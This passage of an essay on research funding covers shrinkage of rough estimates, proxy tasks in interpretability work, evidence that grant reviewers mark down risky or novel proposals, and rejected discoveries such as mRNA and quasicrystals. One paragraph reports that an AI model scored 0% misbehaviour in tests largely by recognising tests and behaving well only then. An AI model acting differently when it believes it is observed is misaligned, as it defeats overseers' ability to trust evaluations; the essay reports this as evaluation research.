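Dario Amodei, who later helped invent the debate game, worked out this model for GiveWell. Its correction can be severe. If the prior mean and standard deviation are both 1, and an advocate estimates that a speculative project is worth 20 with an error of 10, the fraction in the brackets is 1/(1 + 100). The corrected value is then 1 + 19/101, or about 1.2. A second project has a checked estimate of 3, with an error of 0.5. Its fraction is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so its corrected value is 2.6. This is well above the speculative project's corrected value, although the second project's original estimate was less than a sixth as large.

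The discount is fairer than it looks. If a funder estimated the value of 30 speculative proposals that were all really worth 1, and the estimates had errors of 10, the highest estimate would be about 21. The discount changes the ranking only because the speculative project's estimate is rougher. If both estimates were equally rough, they would shrink by the same proportion and the speculative project would stay ahead.

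Karnofsky also applies this argument to the claim that a large enough payoff justifies a bet at almost any odds. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is X with a standard error of X. The corrected value is then X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 when X is 10 and 0.01 when X is 100. Once X exceeds 1, a larger estimate gives a smaller corrected value. He also worries that if donors took rough estimates at face value, charities would have a strong incentive to announce the most ambitious programme they could think of and keep quiet about the details.

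But this depends on the prior standard deviation. If it is 10 for speculative work, the fraction for the first project becomes 100/(100 + 100), and its corrected value rises to 10.5, four times that of the checked project. The two projects have equal corrected values when the standard deviation is about 3. So the dispute is about how widely the true values of speculative projects vary. If they are mostly similar, an estimate of 20 is almost certainly a mistake, but if a few projects are worth vastly more than the rest, the first project might be one of them.

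GiveWell argues that advocates can't justify taking their estimates literally by saying they have no idea what to expect, since everyone has some experience of how projects turn out. But Karnofsky doubts that anyone can write down the right prior for charities, and prefers to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it. In research funding, this means that much of the decision again depends on who argues best about priors.

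A wide spread in what projects achieve can also count against the long shot. David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's article, considered an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described charities near the top 5% of their kind. If the middle 95% of these charities differ by a factor of 10, the typical one saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, the typical one needs about $4,500. The same problem arises when an advocate cites a famous theory to show how much research can achieve, because the more projects vary, the further a typical one falls below the famous one.

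A bell curve also describes speculative research poorly. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, nearly half of all projects would have a true value below zero. The philosopher Toby Ord, also replying to Karnofsky, agreed that people should adjust rough estimates but objected to using bell curves in the extreme cases. Suppose instead that most speculative projects are worth 1 and a few good ones are worth 20. An estimate of 20 with an error of 10 is then about six times as likely to come from a good project as from one of the others. The corrected value is 3.1 if one project in 50 is good and 2.1 if one in 100 is, so only the first beats the checked project's 2.6. As with project B, a funder would need hundreds of finished projects to tell which of these rates is right.

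Studies of scientists' careers offer some evidence about the average, but not the spread. Hill and colleagues (2025) found that researchers who move far from their earlier work have less impact, which they call the pivot penalty. In *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, researchers who were one standard deviation more specialised had about 26% more impact, measured by citations, though the benefit was smaller for experienced researchers. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, the most productive scientists switched topics less than others in their first 12 years but more than others later on.

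A panel therefore has some reason to expect less from a chemist who is new to theory, but not from theorists who have always studied ion transport, however distant the payoff. Research with low average citations can also include a few enormous successes. And trying unfamiliar things helps researchers learn where to look next, a benefit that the resulting papers don't fully show. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of structural biology laboratories, estimated that their output and citations would have fallen substantially if they had never explored.

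### Small tests on the way to a distant goal

Some researchers have tried to get early feedback without giving up distant goals. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, explains why a team that studies the inner workings of AI models stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer them. The team now wants each project to have a proxy task, a test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal involving future ones. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but only for a fixed period, often two weeks. Then they look for a test of what they have found, or deliberately decide to carry on.

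The team came to this view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into simpler parts that people can try to interpret. They measured progress by how accurately the parts could be recombined to reproduce the original activity. They improved this score but couldn't say what the improvement meant. They learned more by trying to use the parts. For example, they expected detectors built from them to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The method was good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but the team decided that this didn't justify so much of the field's effort.

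Reconstruction accuracy was easy to measure, so this example doesn't show that numbers are better than vague ideas. The team requires that success on a proxy task make you more confident of reaching the goal. By that standard, a correct prediction about a simple crystal might be a good test of a theory, while a 20% increase in conductivity might be poor evidence of progress towards a better battery.

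Google DeepMind's researchers believe that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and they are sceptical of basic science without clear milestones. They admit that undirected work might produce the most important discoveries, and they want part of the field to keep doing it. But they claim that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. This judgement covers one field, and they offer no count to support it.

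They also describe a project that didn't fit their advice. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic spent a month or two studying what an AI model's "assistant" character is, without a clear goal. Eventually they found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to the character, which led to practical tests. The project might have gone nowhere if they had insisted on a test at the start, but the month or two they spent without one was still far shorter than fifteen years.

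Newton and Darwin could compare their theories with evidence long before anyone knew what the theories would be good for. Newton, for example, could check his against the orbits of the planets. One reader objected that neither man could have predicted how his theory would change the world. This seems right, but a panel can ask for early signs that a theory is true without requiring any that it is useful.

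### When the test comes loose from the goal

Critics reply that a proxy can stop tracking its goal without anyone noticing. An early test is informative only to the extent that good projects pass it more often than bad ones. If 20 of 1,000 speculative projects are good, and 90% of the good ones and 30% of the others pass, then 312 projects pass and 5.8% of those are good, nearly three times the original share. If researchers then learn how to pass the test and 85% of the bad projects pass too, 851 projects pass and only 2.1% of those are good. The test is now almost useless, but the pass rate has risen from 31% to 85%, which would look like progress to a funder watching that figure.

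Something like this happened in Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They caught the problem because they could look inside the model and had a reason to distrust a perfect score. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the search for full understanding partly on the grounds that it makes it easier to work out what is really going on.

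Google DeepMind's team recognises the danger and tells researchers to keep asking how their test might mislead them. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would score very well on a badly chosen test but miss real deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* is less optimistic. It argues that when a field tries to track both understanding and measurable results, the measurable results crowd out the understanding.

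Preferring research that can be checked soon is justified when an early result would change a well-informed person's mind about the eventual payoff, when someone keeps checking that it still should, and when estimates of speculative projects are rough compared with the real differences between them. A panel has a good reason to turn down the theory of ion transport if its authors won't test it on a simple crystal. The panel's reason is much weaker if it objects that the theory won't have improved a battery within the year, since a true and important theory could easily fail that test.

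## Do grant reviewers mark down risky and novel proposals?

Grant reviewers tend to mark down research that differs greatly from earlier work or could easily fail. In most studies the penalty is modest, and it depends on how researchers define novelty and risk. Some of it seems to arise when reviewers meet to discuss the proposals. It is much harder to tell whether the penalty is larger than such proposals deserve, because funders rarely learn what rejected projects would have achieved.

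### Reviewers on their own

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the best experiment on individual reviewers. The team worked with an American medical school that was about to award grants for research on hormonal disease. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers and gave each one 15 proposals, picked at random from 150, which produced 2,130 reviews. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them, so neither an applicant's reputation nor a colleague's opinion could influence their judgement.

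Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty with the standard keywords librarians use to index medical papers. A proposal was more novel if more of its pairs of keywords had never appeared together in an earlier paper. Evaluators gave lower scores to more novel proposals. In an earlier version, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), one standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal's rank by about 4.5 percentile points, or roughly seven places out of 150. The published version compares this effect with the effect of an evaluator's expertise. Evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own field, which lowered scores by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale.

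The penalty fell on the most novel proposals, while among the less novel ones, scores rose with novelty. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, describe a similar pattern at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Packalen and Bhattacharya found that the NIH was more likely to fund work on ideas 7 to 10 years old than work on older or newer ones. Reviewers seem to prefer moderately novel work.

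Boudreau and colleagues think that experts are harsher on proposals in their own field because they notice more faults, and that evaluators misunderstand ideas from outside the established way of thinking. But their experiment provides weaker evidence about novelty than about expertise, because they could assign evaluators to proposals at random but couldn't randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else about it the same. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that very novel proposals really have worse prospects.

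### Risk is not the same as novelty

In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, which contradicted decades of medical opinion. The idea was very novel but fairly simple to test. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that it inflamed the stomach. Judah Folkman's research on how tumours grow blood vessels was much riskier. Other scientists thought it so uncertain and technically difficult that few joined in for over a decade, and by then follow-up work might no longer have counted as novel.

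These examples come from *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025), the largest study of risk in grant review. Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 cycles of the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. When a grant ends, the scientist can apply to renew it, and a panel judges the application. The NIH renewed 45.2% of the grants in their data. They asked whether the NIH was less likely to renew the risky ones.

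They measured risk in four ways, using the papers each grant produced. "Extreme tails" is the gap in citation rank between a grant's most cited and least cited papers. "Disruption" is high when later papers cite the grant's work but not the earlier research it built on. "Pivoting" is how far the scientist moved from their own previous topics. "Standing out" is how far the grant's topics differed from those proposed by other scientists funded through the same panel. The table gives differences in renewal rates in percentage points, adjusted for factors such as the scientist's age, citations and institution.

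| Measure of risk | Safest tenth against the middle | Riskiest tenth against the middle | Riskiest against safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme tails | +5.1 | −4.4 | −9.5 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | −11.1 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | −6.9 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | −4.0 |

On every measure, more than half of the gap comes from high renewal rates among the safest grants, and for disruption the share is four fifths. So NIH panels seem to reward very safe work more than they punish very risky work.

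Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that novel work was more likely to be renewed, by about as much as risky work was less likely to be. They measured different things from Boudreau and colleagues, whose finding appears to conflict with theirs. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted a pair of keywords as novel if it had first appeared in any paper within the previous three years, so their measure partly picks up work on newly popular topics. The novel work in their data had also already led to publications, whereas the evaluators at the medical school had only a proposal to judge.

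Their measures of risk have a similar limitation. They are based on how the research turned out, and even a cautious plan can produce one famous paper and one that is ignored. Azoulay and Greenblatt also left out grants that produced no papers, so total failures are missing. They couldn't see who applied for renewal, but they argue that most scientists did, since the NIH approved 34.5% of renewal applications in 2015 and renewed 35.9% of the grants in their data that year. If many scientists hadn't applied, the second figure would be well below the first. They call their results correlations and don't claim that risk caused the lower renewal rates.

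### Who gets away with it

The European Research Council (ERC) was set up in 2007 explicitly to fund risky research with large potential gains. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, checked whether the ERC selected people who had done such research before. They treated a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Applicants with a record of very novel papers were less likely to win a grant, even if they had also written highly cited papers.

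The penalty was larger for researchers early in their careers, but those at leading institutions escaped it. Franzoni and Veugelers take this to mean that panels tolerate unusual work from people and places they trust. This may be favouritism, but a leading institution might also have better equipment and might have picked its young researchers carefully, in which case where an applicant works is useful information for the panel. Azoulay and Greenblatt likewise found a smaller penalty for risk among members of the US National Academy of Sciences, but their sample had too few members for them to be sure.

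The effect was bigger in a Swiss programme for ambitious collaborative research. The researchers who studied it reported in Research Professional News that lead applicants with a history of novel work scored 0.7 points lower on a six-point scale and were 31% less likely to win funding.

Both studies measure how panels treat applicants with novel publication records, and a panel may treat such applicants badly without noticing anything novel about their proposals. Novel papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals and take longer to collect citations. A panel member for the ERC's early-career grants looks at more than 100 proposals in a round, so some members probably save time by judging applicants on their publication lists.

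Rejection by the ERC also seems to have changed what applicants did next. Young applicants who failed but could apply again went on to produce less novel work than those who succeeded, and Veugelers and colleagues think they were preparing a safer application. This is some evidence that people stop proposing what judges dislike. In a survey that Azoulay and Greenblatt cite, 78% of scientists with awards from Fast Grants, a programme set up during the COVID-19 pandemic, said they would have changed their research substantially if funders' demands had not constrained them, though they may not all have done so.

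### What happens when the panel meets

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder in Denmark, asks reviewers to score each proposal independently before a panel meets to choose the winners. Feliciani, Christensen, Walsh and Franzoni could therefore study the two stages separately in *Selecting for novelty* (2026), a working paper that Franzoni and Veugelers summarise. The paper covers about ten years of proposals and uses several measures of novelty. One measure identifies proposals on subjects that entered the standard medical vocabulary only later, so other scientists eventually took up at least some of the novel ideas.

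Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the meetings, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same call, budget and average score. The foundation funded 21.4% of proposals overall, so this is a relative reduction of about 7 to 9%.

An experiment by Lane and colleagues suggests how a meeting could have this effect. They showed evaluators other people's scores and let them revise their own. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones.

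Suppose five reviewers all give a conventional proposal 7 out of 10, while a bold proposal gets 9, 9, 7, 5 and 5. Both average 7. The reviewers then learn the average. Those above it move halfway towards it, and those below it move a quarter of the way. The bold proposal's scores become 8, 8, 7, 5.5 and 5.5, and its average falls to 6.8. The conventional proposal stays at 7 and now ranks higher. This small difference can matter a great deal at a funder like the NIH, which decides mainly on the average score, according to Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*.

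The bold proposal loses because the five reviewers disagreed about it, even though none of them has anything against novelty. This explanation works only if novel proposals divide reviewers more than conventional ones do, and the evidence for that is mixed. Gallo and Schmaling, in *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers’ Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*, asked experienced reviewers to score an imaginary proposal after reading mock comments that described different levels of risk. Scores varied more when the risk was higher. But Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites research on 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about as much over conventional papers as over novel ones. Lane and colleagues' result therefore explains a penalty for risk better than a penalty for novelty. It would help to know whether the Danish penalty remains when novel and conventional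 proposals have the same spread of scores as well as the same average.

Over three years, Kristin Oxley of the Research Council of Norway observed 75 panels at five funders and interviewed 82 panellists. In *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review* (Oxley, 2025), she reports that panellists pay more attention to a proposal's faults than to its potential and prefer sure outcomes to unsure ones. Discussion tends to strengthen both habits. Some funders make this worse by telling reviewers that a proposal with a top score should have no faults.

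Oxley also found that panellists who can fund only a few proposals come to see their job as rejecting the rest, so they look for reasons to say no. This matches Shafir's explanation of the child custody experiment, and it would put risky proposals at a disadvantage. If Oxley is right, the problem may be getting worse at the NIH. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026) reports that success rates there fell from about 20% to about 13% in the 2025 financial year.

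Oxley's observations are good evidence of how panellists talk and think. They don't show how many novel proposals lose out because of this, since she couldn't rerun the same panel without the discussion. Wang cites a large study by Carpenter and colleagues that comes closer to measuring the effect. Discussion moved about one application in ten across the likely funding line, more often down than up. Small imbalances like this would be enough to produce the Danish result. If discussion lifted 5 in every 100 conventional proposals over the line and dropped 5 below it, it would only need to lift 4 in every 100 novel proposals and drop 6 to create a gap of two percentage points.

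There is a case for holding meetings anyway. *Meetings that matter* (Oxley, 2025) argues that panellists read proposals more systematically when they know they will have to discuss them, because they care how they look to their colleagues. But meetings don't seem to make different panels agree more. Fogelholm and colleagues had two randomly chosen panels assess the same 65 proposals, and the panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. A funder might get much of the benefit Oxley describes by making reviewers expect a discussion but basing its decisions on the scores they gave beforehand, though nobody seems to have tested this.

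Discussion can't be the only source of the penalty, since the evaluators in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment never discussed the proposals. They may have been harsher than the Danish reviewers because they were judging early ideas, many of them outside their own field, and because the penalty came from a small number of extremely novel proposals. The Danish study is the best evidence that meetings make things worse for novel research, but it covers only one funder, and other funders run their meetings differently.

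The luck of which reviewers an applicant gets probably affects their chances far more than the penalty's two percentage points. Wang describes a simulation that Graves and colleagues based on the scores of 2,705 Australian applications. Of the 620 that won funding, 59% would sometimes have lost with different reviewers. But this luck evens out across applicants over time, so only the penalty, which always counts against the same kind of proposal, gives researchers a reason to change what they propose.

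### The weight of feasibility

A panel that cares a lot about whether a plan will work can penalise bold research even if it doesn't dislike risk or novelty. Franzoni and Veugelers report that reviewers' overall scores depend about twice as much on a proposal's approach and methods as on its potential impact.

Suppose the team trying to raise a battery material's conductivity scores 9 for approach and 5 for impact, and the team working on the theory of ion transport scores 5 for approach and 9 for impact. With equal weights, both average 7. If approach counts double, the conductivity team averages 7.7 and the theory team averages 6.3.

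This isn't obviously a mistake. Reviewers can spot a badly designed experiment, but they are largely guessing when they say what a theory will be worth in fifteen years, and it makes sense to give less weight to the rougher of two estimates. On the other hand, if the approach score stands for the chance of success and the impact score for the value of success, then doubling either one doubles the expected value. A fixed double weight for approach is hard to defend on those terms, especially when impact varies much more between proposals than the chance of success does. (Many funders ask for a single score that merges the two, which makes it impossible to tell which one a reviewer had in mind.)

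Doubts about feasibility can also be scientific, about whether nature works as the proposal assumes, or practical, about whether the team can carry out the plan. Azoulay and Greenblatt give the example of making human insulin in bacteria in the late 1970s. Scientists already knew the basic method of splicing genes, so the scientific risk was low, but the work was technically hard and rivals might finish first. In early attempts to turn the immune system against cancer, the main risk was scientific, because nobody knew whether a treatment could attack tumours and spare healthy tissue.

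Funding can remove some doubts about whether a project is practical. Trattner and LaRosa argue that a question can be clear long before the means to study it exist, so funders need a way to pay for the work in between.

The NIH now asks reviewers to score rigour and feasibility separately, and its *Cheat Sheet Reviewer Guide* makes the importance of the research the main factor in the overall score. This sounds like a sensible correction, but the ERC had also asked for risky research, so reviewers may not follow the new guidance.

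### Is the penalty too large?

Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some extra scrutiny of risky projects is justified, because scientists may be overconfident about their own ideas and a stricter standard can screen out failures that would have taught us little. But they suspect the NIH goes too far, and offer two kinds of evidence.

Panels know little in advance about a new scientist or an unfamiliar field. A project in these cases might turn out to be worth far more than anyone expects, and a funder that tries it can stop later. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore argue that funders should tolerate more risk here. On most of their measures, the NIH tolerated less risk from new investigators. It also penalised pivoting and standing out more heavily when the research was very novel, though novelty made no clear difference to the penalties for extreme tails and disruption.

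This argument depends on what kind of uncertainty the panel faces. Under the formula for correcting rough estimates, the discount should be smaller when the true value of projects varies more, and larger when the estimates contain more error. Both probably apply to a new investigator in an unfamiliar field. The harsher treatment is a mistake if such projects vary enormously in value, but may be reasonable if reviewers can't judge them.

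Azoulay and Greenblatt also looked at grants that the NIH had renewed and counted how often patents cited the papers that followed. Riskier grants led to more patent citations on all four measures of risk, although for one measure, extreme tails, the result reversed once they took account of how productive the first grant had been. They draw on an idea that the economist Gary Becker used to study discrimination. If an employer holds one group of applicants to a higher standard, those hired from that group should perform better than the other hires. By the same reasoning, the better results of risky grants would suggest that panels had held them to a higher standard.

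But a panel that holds every grant to the same standard can produce the same results. Suppose a panel knows exactly what each grant will be worth and renews every grant worth at least 10. The values of safe grants are spread evenly between 10 and 12, and those of risky grants between 0 and 30. The panel renews all the safe grants and two thirds of the risky ones. The renewed safe grants are worth 11 on average, and the renewed risky grants are worth 20. As Azoulay and Greenblatt found, a smaller share of the risky grants is renewed, but those that are renewed do better. This is a serious problem for the argument, since risky research is supposed to vary more in value. To avoid it, one would have to compare risky and safe grants that only just won renewal.

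Patent citations are also a limited measure of value. They reflect use by industry, which is a benefit, but theoretical work might matter a great deal and not be cited in a patent for decades.

Studies of published research disagree about whether bold work has worse prospects on average. Franzoni and Veugelers describe research by Foster and colleagues on chemists who studied previously unexplored relationships. These chemists were more likely both to have a great success and to fail, and the expected reward was too small to justify the risk to them. But Jian Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that papers with new combinations of references received more citations on average, with a wider spread. Marking down proposals somewhat seems most justified when scientists pivot. Hill and colleagues found a pivot penalty, and Azoulay and Greenblatt report that scientists who had pivoted published fewer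 papers in the next cycle of their grants, although those papers received more citations in patents.

The evidence gives some reason to think that reviewers mark down research too heavily when it is risky in other ways, but it doesn't establish that they do, or by how much.

### The projects nobody can see

Most of these doubts would be easier to settle if researchers knew what happened to rejected proposals. Azoulay and Greenblatt could study only scientists who had already won a grant. They regard their figures as a lower bound on the penalty, because the riskiest proposals may never have won a first grant. But they also can't tell whether those proposals would have been any good.

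Studies of how well reviewers predict success have the same gap. Wang cites Lindner and Nakamura, who argue that a correlation between scores and later citations among funded grants is not a valid test of reviewers' judgement, because the funder has already rejected most of the low scorers and the few it funds are special cases. Barnett and colleagues studied whether divisive proposals do better, but had results for only 227 of 2,063 applications. Proposals that one reviewer loved and the others disliked were probably among those missing.

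When the American government's stimulus package gave the NIH extra money, its heart and lung institute funded 165 grants that it would normally have rejected. Danthi and colleagues found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar between these and 458 grants that had met the usual standard. This is a good reason to doubt that the standard separates better projects from worse ones very precisely, but it isn't evidence that risky projects in particular deserved more money.

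Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, wants the NIH to publish the scores of all applications, including unsuccessful ones, so that outsiders can check whether it supports a wide range of ideas. The NIH instead proposed in August 2026 to replace exact scores with broad categories. The "Competitive" category would cover the 26th to the 50th percentile and hide any two-point difference within that range.

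Publishing the scores would let researchers look for penalties at many more funders. It would do less to show whether the penalties are excessive, because many rejected projects never go ahead. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists abandon between a third and a half of the research that funders turn down.

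## Rejected research that later succeeded, and what it proves

Critics of research funding often tell stories about great discoveries that reviewers turned down. For such a story to support the claim that argument favours quick, measurable results, the reviewers must have objected that the results were too far off or too hard to measure. In three of the best-known cases, their main objections were different.

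The stories also tend to mix up refusals of money, rejections of papers and disbelief. A funder who refuses money can stop the work altogether, whereas a journal that rejects a paper is judging work already done. Colleagues who don't believe a result may only upset the person who discovered it.

### Messenger RNA

Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist, joined the University of Pennsylvania in 1989 and spent the next decade trying to turn messenger RNA (mRNA) into a medicine. Cells use mRNA to carry the instructions for making proteins, so an injection of synthetic mRNA might make a patient's body produce a protein it needs. In 2023 Karikó shared the Nobel Prize in medicine with the immunologist Drew Weissman for work that made the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 possible.

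Some evidence already supported the idea. According to the Nobel Prize's *Scientific background 2023* (2023), Philip Felgner and colleagues injected mRNA into living muscle in 1990 and found that the muscle made the protein it encoded. In 1992 another team used mRNA to treat a hormonal disorder in rodents. But most researchers thought mRNA was too unstable for medicine and preferred DNA. Synthetic mRNA also provoked an immune reaction, which even Karikó and Weissman at first saw as an advantage.

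Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers (2021), in *Funding Risky Research*, report that Karikó submitted more than 20 grant applications, first to her university and the American Heart Association and then to the NIH, and was repeatedly refused. She lost her faculty position in 1995. The paper quotes reviews only from 2007 and 2012, so the reasons for the earlier refusals are unclear.

NIH reviewers placed her 2007 proposal in the lower half, and the panel didn't discuss it. Two reviewers called the work novel, while the third complained of a "relative lack of novelty". They wanted more preliminary data and thought some of the experiments would probably fail. Reviewers of a 2012 proposal also asked for more preliminary data. Weissman remembers others writing that mRNA would never make a good treatment. These are all doubts about whether the work would succeed, and none of the quoted comments is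 about a distant or unmeasurable payoff. Both proposals were about stroke, so the success of a vaccine doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong.

The way her university judged her is closer to what the critics have in mind. Every year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó she was ‘not of faculty quality’* (2023), her head of department listened to her for a few minutes and then scolded her for bringing in too little money per square foot of laboratory. Money per square foot is a poor proxy for the value of research. Using it also penalised her again for the same refusals, since the money came from the panels that had turned her down.

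In 2005, Karikó and Weissman published their main discovery, that immune cells react to synthetic mRNA because it lacks small chemical changes that mammals make to their own RNA. When the two scientists replaced uridine, one of the synthetic mRNA's building blocks, with a natural variant called pseudouridine, the cells stopped reacting. Pederson recounts in *Tributaries of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* that three journals had rejected the paper, and that one called it "an incremental advancement". *From rejection to the Nobel Prize* (2023) names two of the journals as Nature and Science. The "incremental" criticism was that the paper added too little, not that it was too speculative.

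Popular accounts exaggerate how badly the work was neglected. Franzoni and colleagues found that the 2005 paper had 500 citations by 2015, an average of about 50 a year. The Inquirer's claim that for a long time other scientists cited it only a few times a year can therefore be right only about the early years. One of Weissman's NIH grants, for a project unconnected with mRNA, paid for part of his early work with Karikó, and she later held an NIH grant for small companies, although Weissman recalls in Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel* (2023) that the pair couldn't get funding.

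Opinion changed as other people solved the remaining problems. Pieter Cullis's laboratory developed fatty particles that could carry mRNA safely into cells, and a group at the NIH worked out how to stabilise the coronavirus protein that the vaccines instruct cells to make. A reviewer in 1995 would have been right to doubt that mRNA would work as a drug in the form scientists could then make, but the refusals to pay someone to look for a better form look much harder to defend. Franzoni and colleagues think the refusals may reflect either the panels' dislike of risk or Karikó's failure, at that stage, to deal with the immune reaction.

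### Quasicrystals

On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist visiting the US National Bureau of Standards, passed a beam of electrons through an alloy of aluminium and manganese. The pattern they made looked the same when rotated by a tenth of a turn. According to the textbooks, the atoms in a crystal repeat at regular intervals, which allows a pattern to look the same after a half, a third, a quarter or a sixth of a turn but not a tenth. Shechtman had found a quasicrystal, in which the atoms are ordered but their arrangement never exactly repeats.

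Shechtman's colleagues sensibly objected that ordinary crystals fused at different angles, known as twins, can produce a similar pattern. Shechtman had thought of this himself and spent the afternoon looking for twins without finding any, according to NIST's *The Nobel Moment*. John Cahn, a senior scientist at the bureau, at first told him to go away but soon became a supporter. But Shechtman recalled in an interview that the head of his research group called him a disgrace and asked him to leave.

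The dates in Shechtman's *The Discovery of Quasi-Periodic Materials* (2018) don't fit the popular story, told by the American public broadcaster WSIU, that he spent two years unable to publish. For most of those two years he had no explanation for the pattern. After his colleague Ilan Blech proposed one, they sent a paper to the Journal of Applied Physics in the summer of 1984, which rejected it in September. Shechtman, Cahn and two others then wrote a shorter paper, which reached Physical Review Letters on 9 October and appeared on 12 November.

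The American Physical Society (2011) attributed Shechtman's early trouble with journals to how revolutionary his discovery was. But Riordon, in *Metallic Phase with Long-Range Orientational Order and No Translational Symmetry*, quotes Shechtman as saying that the first journal's editors thought the paper would not reach the right readers and suggested a metallurgical journal. He took the advice, and a metallurgical journal accepted the paper. The first journal's editors may, however, have given a polite reason instead of the real one.

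Within days of the short paper's publication, scientists around the world called to say they had seen the same thing. The International Union of Crystallography insisted on X-ray measurements, which required larger crystals. French and Japanese researchers supplied such crystals in 1987, and in 1991 a committee of the union published a new definition of a crystal that included Shechtman's.

Shechtman met resistance because his results contradicted an accepted theory. His critics thought he had misread a measurement, and better measurements changed their minds. Nobody in these accounts refused him money or complained that his results were too far off or impossible to measure. Bisht and colleagues argue from this case that an AI model trained on published papers would probably have discarded the pattern as an error. That may be true, but a bias towards accepted theory can hurt a one-year project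 as easily as a fifteen-year one.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. In the 1980s, several groups discovered an efficient way to train networks with more than one layer of units. They expected it to solve speech recognition and computer vision. It worked moderately well for speech and very well for reading handwriting, but its other results were disappointing, and many researchers concluded that nobody would ever train a network with many layers from scratch.

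Geoffrey Hinton described three later rejections in his lecture for the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. A friend on the committee of one machine learning conference told him that it had rejected his paper because it had already accepted another on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). In about 2009, a reviewer for a second conference wrote that papers on neural networks had no place there. The leading conference on computer vision rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues, although Hinton says their system beat the best existing ones. The reason given, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, was that a system based on neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

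This case is nearly the opposite of what the critics claim. LeCun's group had the better score, but the reviewers rejected the paper because they wanted understanding. A panel that cared only about measurable results would have accepted it.

A measurement also ended the argument. In a 2012 contest, programs had to name the main object in a photograph and could make five guesses. A network built by two of Hinton's students failed on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Hinton recalls that the leaders of computer vision admitted they had been wrong and switched to neural networks within a year. (Speech researchers had started to switch earlier, after other students of his slightly beat the best existing system in 2009.)

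The networks of the 1980s disappointed because they needed far more labelled examples and computing power than anyone had. Doubters at the time were right that the networks wouldn't work, but they were mistaken about the reason. Some funders may well have refused money in the lean years because any results were too far off, which would support the critics. But these conference rejections aren't evidence of that, since the reviewers were judging finished papers.

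### Why winners make poor evidence

It is hard to judge these refusals fairly when we know what happened later. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and say how likely each possible outcome had been. He told some groups how the war had ended, giving each a different ending. These people tended to rate the ending they had heard as more likely than people who had heard none did. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Someone who knows about the vaccines will likewise find Karikó's early proposals more promising than a careful reader could have in 1995.

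Survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted, is at least as serious. In his lecture, Hinton listed three theories that had sounded silly: that the continents had drifted apart, that large networks could learn to translate languages with no built-in knowledge, and that a natural remedy grows stronger the more you dilute it. Reviewers who rejected all three would have been wrong about the first two, but they would have been wrong far more often if they had accepted every theory that sounded silly.

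Shechtman worried about ending up like the believers in polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. He later credited his success partly to tenacity, courage and belief in himself. His chief opponent, the chemist Linus Pauling, had these qualities too, but he spent the last decade of his life wrongly trying to explain quasicrystals away as increasingly elaborate arrangements of twinned crystals.

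The stories also leave out discoveries that discouragement prevented. NIST mentions that at least one other scientist saw patterns like Shechtman's before he did, filed them away and went back to more conventional research. If Shechtman had done the same, nobody would now cite quasicrystals as rejected research that later succeeded. Famous cases omit the bad ideas that reviewers stopped, which can make reviewers look worse than they are, and also the good ideas they stopped permanently, which can make them look better.

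### What happened to rejected papers

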